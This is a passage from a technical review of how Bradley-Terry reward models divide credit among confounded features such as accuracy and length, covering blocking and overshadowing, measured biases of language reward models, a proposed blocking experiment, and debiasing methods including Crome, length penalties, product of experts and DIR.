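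The experiment closest to Kamin's design comes from reinforcement learning. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most agents then had a second stage of training with another goal. To measure what the agents had learned to value, the researchers put two objects in each new maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. A form of the Bradley-Terry model, fitted to three-quarters of these choices, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

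One agent trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross. It valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on the red cross, and its value for red increased. The same pattern held across the other agents. When the second goal shared a feature with the first, agents learned less about the second goal's new feature than when the two goals had nothing in common. Both groups trained in two stages of equal length, so the amount of training does not explain the difference.

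Brown and Young compare their account of these results to the Rescorla-Wagner model. The values of an object's features add up to a total v, and training changes them in proportion to

(1 − τv) σ(v)(1 − σ(v))

where τ is a fitted constant. Learning stops when v reaches 1/τ, which corresponds to λ in the Rescorla-Wagner model. The fitted value of τ is 0.698, so the limit is 1.43. By contrast, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on unanimous labels has no such limit.

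The model also gives each feature a learning rate, which corresponds to salience. The fitted rates were 8.9 for the cross shape, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond shape. These rates are consistent with the agents' behaviour. After training on a red cross, an agent strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but after training on a red diamond, it preferred red objects to diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had a rate of only 1.6.

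A simplified version of the model shows how blocking and salience combine. Suppose all values start at zero and features differ only in their learning rates. Training on the red cross alone gives the cross shape a value of 0.95 and red a value of 0.48. If the agent trains on the red diamond first, red already has a value of 0.81 when training on the red cross begins, and the cross shape gains only 0.41.

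The order of training explains less of the overall pattern than this example might suggest. A version of the model that left out the order had an average prediction error of 0.153, compared with 0.151 for the full model and 0.204 for a version that used only the last stage. Much of the effect may therefore come from the shared feature earning reward in both stages, as in the earlier example of competition in shuffled training. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each sequence of goals. Their agents are policies that learn from reward, not reward models that learn from comparisons, so the results support blocking and salience in neural networks but don't show whether they occur under the Bradley-Terry loss.

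### Biases of language reward models

A language reward model may favour a feature because the annotators did, because training gave it weight that should have gone to another feature, or because the labels did not determine its value. To distinguish these explanations, we need to compare the model's scores with both the training labels and people's judgements of the feature on its own.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on the Skywork pairs. They asked a language model to rewrite an answer so that it had more of one feature, such as length or jargon, and then to rewrite the result without that feature. Because both versions had been rewritten, they differed less in other ways. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 such pairs.

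**Structure.** In the study, the reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, while annotators preferred it in 65.5% of the training pairs. Even a small weight on structure can produce such a gap when everything else is equal. To tell whether the models exaggerate the annotators' preference, we would have to compare the size of the score difference with the log-odds in the labels. The models disagreed with the majority of the human judges on only about 15% of these pairs. The simplest explanation is that the models learned a preference that was present in the labels.

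Annotators favoured jargon only slightly in the training pairs, but the reward models favoured it much more often than the judges did and disagreed with them on more than half of the rewritten pairs. The models may have learned to favour jargon because it accompanied something else annotators liked in the training data, such as expertise. The original annotators may also have liked jargon more than the later judges did. The study did not test for competition, which would require comparing what a model learns about jargon with and without the accompanying feature.

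The reward models reportedly preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time. This bias is much weaker than the one towards structure, and the labels may explain it, since those in *A Long Way to Go* also leaned slightly towards longer answers. Those labels don't show whether annotators liked the length itself or the extra information that usually comes with it. The rewritten answers added words without adding much information, and the reward models often disagreed with the judges about them. Some of the weight the models put on length may therefore come from learning to reward completeness.

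**Flattery.** The reward models favoured flattering answers about as often as the human judges did, although the models and humans often disagreed about which ones. There was therefore no clear excess preference that feature competition could explain. General-purpose language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. These models were not the ones trained on the Skywork pairs, so their preference for flattery is not evidence about how Bradley-Terry training assigns credit.

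Reward models trained on the same preference labels can still score answers differently, and the labels cannot explain that difference. Christian and colleagues had ten public reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data, but the one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one based on Llama to versions of "Freedom".

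Among the ten models, the Gemma-based ones gave an average of five of their ten highest scores to answers about relationships and none to answers about individual achievement. The Llama-based ones gave an average of 3.67 to relationships and 2.33 to achievement. This difference existed before reward-model training, since the original language models showed it in the probabilities they gave to such words, even before developers had trained them to follow instructions.

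This is the best evidence in language reward models for a direction that the labels do not fully determine. The labels probably constrained it somewhat, because the gap narrowed during Christian and colleagues' training runs. The comparisons must have contained some relevant information, or changes elsewhere in the network must have affected these words. The study did not test whether the inherited preference blocked other learning.

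### The missing blocking experiment

None of these studies runs a full blocking design on a Bradley-Terry reward model. Such an experiment would need an established feature, such as accuracy, and a new one that researchers can add to any answer without changing its content, such as a decorative line at the end. It could use three groups, all starting from the same language model:

| Group | First stage: preferred answer | Second stage: preferred answer | Test |
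|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Correct | Correct, with the line | Same answer with and without the line |
| Control | Polite | Correct, with the line | Same answer with and without the line |
| Line alone | Polite | Equally correct, with the line | Same answer with and without the line |

In every training pair, the rejected answer lacks the features listed for the preferred one but is otherwise as similar to it as possible. The difference between the pretrained and control groups measures blocking, and the difference between the control and line-alone groups measures overshadowing. All groups should have the same number of pairs and rate of annotator agreement, so that they differ only in what they have learned.

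The language model may already have a bias for or against the decorative line. To cancel this bias, the researchers could reverse the line's role in half of the runs, putting it in the rejected answer instead of the preferred one. They should also measure the difference in scores, not just which version wins.

The predictions come from the earlier calculations for the linear model. If the first stage gives correct answers a 0.9 chance of winning, and annotators then choose the correct answer with the line 90% of the time, only the control group should gain weight on the line on average. If annotators always choose that answer, both groups should gain weight on the line, and blocking should gradually fade. The researchers would therefore need to test the models at several points during training.

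Researchers could separate competition for credit from changes in the network's features by running the experiment twice. In the first run, they would train only the final layer, so the reward would be linear in fixed features and the predictions should hold closely once the features' scales are measured. In the second, they would train the whole network. If blocking is stronger in the second run, they could fit a new final layer to test whether the internal states still distinguish answers with the line from answers without it. If they do, the network still represents the line, but the reward model gives it too little weight. If they don't, early learning about accuracy has either prevented the network from representing the line or removed that representation.

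## Data and training methods that separate confounded features

When training labels don't show whether annotators preferred accuracy or length, a developer can collect data that would differ between the two cases, or change how training divides credit between the features. Only new data can reveal what the annotators were judging. A new training method replaces one default division of credit with another, which may be better or worse.

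### Adding pairs of equal length

Suppose again that the correct answer in every training pair is also 100 words longer, and that annotators choose it 90% of the time. These labels determine only that the weights on accuracy (w_A) and length (w_B) add up to 2.197. The developer now adds pairs in which both answers have the same length but only one is correct. In these pairs, the correct answer's reward is higher by w_A alone, so the annotators' choices determine w_A, and subtracting it from 2.197 gives w_B.

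| Correct answer chosen at equal length | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 0 | 2.20 |

Annotators who judge only accuracy produce the top row, and those who judge only length produce the bottom row. The two rows differ only on the new pairs.

At the same choice probability, an equal-length pair provides a quarter as much information about how the weight is split between length and accuracy as one of the previous section's exceptions, where the correct answer was 100 words shorter. This is because moving one point of weight from length to accuracy changes the correct answer's lead by one point in an equal-length pair and by two in an exception, and information grows with the square of that change. As in the earlier replay example, the developer should mix the new pairs with the original ones so that the weight on length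 can change too.

### How Crome edits answers

Collected data may contain few such pairs, but a language model can write more. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, describe a method of this kind called Crome:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, reads a question and its two answers and lists five attributes that should determine quality, such as accuracy and completeness. The paper calls these causal attributes and treats all other features as spurious.
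2. For each attribute, Gemini writes an improved version of the rejected answer and a worse version of the preferred one, changing as little else as possible. Each new version forms a pair with its original, and the label favours the better of the two.
3. The developer also puts pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
4. A reward model trained only on the original data scores the new pairs, and the developer keeps those on which it is wrong or unsure.
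5. The final reward model trains on the original and new pairs together, about 3.5 times as many as before.

In the bread example, Gemini might replace the right cause with a wrong one and keep the answer at 300 words. The edited pair then differs by 1 in accuracy and 0 in length, like the equal-length pairs above.

For a tie, the developer might put both bread answers under a question about tax relief. Neither answers that question, but one is still 200 words longer. The loss for a tie with score difference z is −½[log σ(z) + log σ(−z)], which gives the update

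Δw_i = η (½ − σ(w·d)) d_i

This is the Bradley-Terry update with a target of ½ instead of 1. It moves the weight on length towards zero, even if the developer doesn't know that length was the problem.

However, these ties teach the model only that length shouldn't matter when both answers are irrelevant. A network could also learn a term for relevance times length. That term is zero for both answers under the tax question, so the tie leaves its weight unchanged. Srivastava and colleagues give a similar example, in which ties teach a model to reward bullet points only in relevant answers. The edited pairs are therefore needed to separate accuracy from length in relevant answers.

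The paper also proves that training on edited pairs can recover the true reward with an error that grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes that all attributes are yes-or-no, that the true reward depends only on the causal attributes and products of two of them, and that each edit flips one causal attribute without affecting any spurious one. Spurious attributes are then the same in both versions, so their separate terms cancel. The edited pairs therefore determine the causal weights but provide no evidence about the separate weights on spurious attributes, which the proof sets to zero by choosing the solution with the smallest total absolute weight.

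The table gives accuracy in percent for Bradley-Terry models based on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that adds answers from other questions and produces a data set of similar size. reWordBench repeats the RewardBench comparisons after changes that should not affect quality, such as paraphrasing.

| Training | Held-out pairs of the original kind | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
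| Original pairs only | 74.6 | 79.1 | 61.5 |
| RRM | 74.8 | 83.5 | 65.7 |
| Crome | 74.0 | 85.5 | 69.8 |

Crome's advantage appears only on the two benchmarks, as we would expect if the original pairs seldom separate good features from misleading ones. Its largest gain over the original model was in safety, where accuracy rose from 69.3% to 84.1%. RRM did better on difficult chat questions, with 69.2% against Crome's 65.8%.

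Some of the gain may come from what Gemini learned about good answers in training. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Gemma-3-27B, as the editor, using reward models that take both answers as input together. Accuracy on reWordBench fell from 72.7% to 67.9%, still above RRM's 64.7%. These benchmarks do not measure how much weight moved from any particular spurious feature to the accuracy of the answers.

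### Edits that change too much

An edit meant to change only accuracy can easily change length too, since a correct explanation may need more words than a wrong one. If each worsened answer is also 50 words shorter, the lead in the edited pairs is w_A + 0.5w_B. The two weights are still identifiable, but each pair gives only a quarter as much information about the split as an equal-length pair with the same choice probability. If the worsened answers are 100 words shorter, the edited pairs repeat the original confounding and give no information about the split.

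Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that editing one feature also changes others, although their proof assumes it doesn't. To address this, they also place edited pairs under unrelated questions and label them as ties. In their tests, adding any kind of tie they tried worked better than training with edits alone.

*DynaCF* (2026) uses rules, such as simple substitutions, instead of free-form editing by a language model. The rules change surface features while keeping the main content of the preferred answer. They are more predictable, but someone has to write one for each feature, so they cannot target a feature that nobody has noticed.

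Labels on artificial pairs can also be wrong, because the developer sets them instead of annotators. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs that taught reward models to disfavour five features. Disagreement with human judges fell by 22.8% for vagueness, 17.1% for jargon and 3.4% for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original model had favoured structure about as often as people did and flattery less often, so it had no excess preference for either that needed correcting.

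Someone also has to decide which attributes count as causal. In an example from the Crome paper, a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming, and the causal attributes include format. That is reasonable for this request, but elsewhere the paper gives formatting as a typical spurious feature.

The paper makes one kind of tie by rewriting the rejected answer to match the preferred one on every listed attribute while keeping its other features. If an attribute that matters, such as politeness, is missing from the list, these ties train the reward model to ignore it.

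### Asking annotators for reasons

Annotators can also provide the missing information by explaining their choices. Hwang and colleagues tested this on the robot tasks described earlier, in which the preferred cube was always the larger one and its colour depended on the task. Their network converts each recording into a list of numbers φ, and a fixed language model converts the stated reason into another list, ψ. The method then divides φ into a part along the reason and a remainder:

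φ_reason = (φ·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

The reward is the product of φ and a third list that represents the task description, so it divides into two parts in the same way. Training fits the preferences using only the part along the reason, and penalizes any difference between the two recordings in the other part.

In the linear model, the reason "because it is correct" would select the term w_A A, and the penalty would push the rest of the lead, w_B d_B + w_C d_C, towards zero. If the answers are equally polite, this removes the weight on length and leaves accuracy with the full 2.197. The reason "because it is longer" would do the opposite, so two groups of annotators who make the same choices for different reasons would produce different reward models.

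The table gives reward accuracy after the researchers swapped the colours, with 1,000 comparisons per task. For pairs without a reason, they used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

| Pairs with a reason | Picking | Placing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.820 |
| 25% | 0.783 | 0.940 |
| 50% | 0.767 | 0.947 |
| 100% | 0.820 | 0.940 |

Providing reasons for only a quarter of the pairs gave most of the benefit. When every pair had reasons, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on picking to 0.913 but slightly lowered accuracy on placing, to 0.920. Removing the penalty on the remainder lowered average accuracy across the two tasks from about 0.87 to 0.73.

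These results are weaker evidence than they appear that the reasons added new information. The reasons were simulated, and every pair in this experiment had the same one, that the cube was larger. The language model never saw the cubes, so the network had to learn what "larger" referred to from the same confounded recordings. A network that recognized the task could still have represented "red when picking, blue when placing" along the reason's direction and fitted every label. Because the reason was the same for both tasks, that rule was harder to learn than size, which works for both. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from making the network favor size by default.

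A language reward model may have an advantage here, because pretraining has connected the word "correct" with examples of correct answers. But people can be mistaken about their reasons. An annotator who habitually chooses long answers might sincerely describe them as more complete.

Wang and colleagues used people's written critiques to train reward models that write their own critiques. A correct choice earns one point, plus a bonus if the model's critique makes the human critique's main points. Two models trained this way chose the preferred response more often on held-out pairs than models rewarded only for correct choices. Since human critiques are expensive, the researchers trained another model to predict the reward for pairs that have no human critique.

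### Penalties on length

The remaining methods use the original comparisons and change how training divides credit among features. The simplest is a penalty on large weights, but as the earlier examples showed, it can favour length just because length has a larger scale. Developers who already suspect that length is a problem can target it directly.

A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per word from the finished reward. If accuracy and length each have a weight of 1.10, subtracting 1.10 points per 100 words removes the preference for longer answers. But the penalty does not restore the weight that accuracy lost to length. Accuracy stays at 1.10, whereas it would have had a weight of 2.20 if the annotators had judged nothing else. At equal length, the correct answer wins with probability 0.75.

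Another approach adds a penalty during training for any correlation between reward and length. Suppose that the correct answer to each prompt is 100 words longer than the wrong one, half the answers are correct, and the typical length also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 100 words. The covariance between reward and length is then

0.25(w_A + w_B) + w_B

With the sum of the weights fixed at 2.197, the covariance is zero when length has a weight of −0.55 and accuracy has a weight of 2.75. The length weight has to be negative because accurate answers are longer in these data. If the typical length did not vary between prompts, the covariance would depend only on the sum of the weights, and the penalty could not affect how that sum is split between length and accuracy.

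Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, allow for a curved relationship between length and reward. They first train an ordinary reward model, then fit a small network to predict the model's scores from length alone. Further training penalizes the correlation between the reward and this prediction. The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens (words or word fragments) and then flattened, so a fixed penalty per word would have been too simple.

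The table gives accuracy in percent on held-out human comparisons.

| Base model and training | All pairs | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, length penalty | 70.5 | 79.8 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fitted curve | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| Gemma2-9B, length penalty | 67.3 | 79.4 | 51.8 |
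| Gemma2-9B, fitted curve | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

The fitted curve made accuracy more even across the two groups but barely changed it overall, so the labels provide little reason to choose one reward model over another. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on longer preferred answers to the loss of a shortcut. This is plausible because language models aligned with the new reward also did better in length-adjusted comparisons. However, the authors acknowledge that people may genuinely prefer detailed answers, which tend to be longer.

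*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects the reward model when it scores an answer, rather than during training. The correction targets five stylistic features, including length and the number of exclamation marks. Like a length penalty, it requires the developer to decide in advance which features should not affect the score.

### Blocking used on purpose

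Another method first trains a model of the unwanted feature, then trains the main reward model on what the first model leaves unexplained. Suppose the first model's only input is length. On the confounded pairs, its weight on length reaches 2.197, which predicts the annotators' 90% preference. The developer then freezes this model, adds its reward difference for each pair to that of a new main model, and computes the prediction error from the sum.

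This method causes blocking, with length playing the role of the noise in Kamin's experiment. The method works as intended if accuracy explains choices that length cannot. But here the length model already predicts the correct rate, so the average error is zero and the main model gains no weight on either feature. When the developer discards the length model, the main model gives every answer the same score, so the method has removed the effect of accuracy as well as that of length.

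Adding equal-length pairs restores the main model's accuracy weight but can leave the model strongly favouring short answers once the developer discards the frozen model. If annotators choose the correct answer 90% of the time in both kinds of pair, the main model's accuracy weight settles at 2.20 and its length weight at −2.20. The length weight is negative because it has to cancel the frozen model's contribution during training.

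In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used a technique called product of experts to train a main expert and a bias-only expert together. The main expert had about 7 billion weights, while the bias-only expert had 560 million, a higher learning rate and random noise in its inputs. These differences were meant to steer the bias-only expert towards simple patterns such as length. Only the main expert supplied rewards during reinforcement learning.

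Joint training resembles overshadowing more than blocking. Suppose the bias-only expert takes only length as input and learns three times as fast as the main expert, which takes both features. If both start from zero and train on the confounded pairs, the bias-only expert reaches a weight of 1.32 on length, and the main expert reaches 0.44 on each feature. The table compares the remaining reward with the rewards from other methods. Every row except the last uses perfectly confounded pairs for training.

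| Method | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Correct answer wins at equal length | Correct answer wins when 100 words shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Length penalty | 1.10 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| No correlation with length | 2.75 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Length model first, then discarded | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Joint training, bias-only expert discarded | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
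| Equal-length pairs added | 2.20 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The weights in the last row apply if the annotators judged only accuracy. If they had judged only length, those weights would be 0 for accuracy and 2.20 for length, and the other rows would stay the same.

Real preference data are not perfectly confounded, and Shen and colleagues reduced the length bias. For a model based on Alpaca, the average response length was 513 before reinforcement learning, 689 after training with an ordinary reward model and 586 after training with the main expert. In human evaluations, the main expert's version had a 57% win rate over the ordinary one, counting a tie as half a win. The correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.18 to 0.15, and Shen and colleagues say their method may not eliminate length bias.

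Discarding the bias-only expert may have removed some knowledge of what people valued as well as length bias. In one test the expert chose the preferred response about 67% of the time, almost as often as the main expert. Always choosing the longer response would have been right for about 58% of the test pairs used by Zhao and colleagues, which come from a closely related data set.

According to *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), product of experts and a successor called ODIN, which gives quality and length separate outputs, generally handle only one already identified bias. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng et al., 2025) extends the idea to other known biases with a method called DIR. For length, a small classifier predicts from the reward model's internal states which of two responses is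 longer, and training changes those states to make the prediction harder. If length and accuracy always vary together, the classifier can also use signs of accuracy, so hiding length also hides accuracy.

Li and colleagues also tested DIR on an artificial bias. They added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 70% of the affected training pairs and to the rejected response in the other 30%, which provided evidence against the phrase. With 40% of the data affected, accuracy on test pairs where only the rejected response had the phrase was 82.6% with ordinary training and 88.6% with DIR.

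For length, they used each reward model to train two language models and averaged the results over nine benchmarks:

| Reward used in training | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | OpenRLHF Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.8 | 55.7 |
| Public Skywork reward model | 63.3 | 56.9 |
| Length penalty | 61.4 | 56.5 |
| Product of experts | 63.1 | 57.9 |
| DIR | 66.2 | 59.3 |

DIR had the highest average for both models, but more than three-quarters of its gain over the starting Llama 3.1 model came from one trivia test. It also reduced the correlation between length and reward only slightly, from 0.533 to 0.468.
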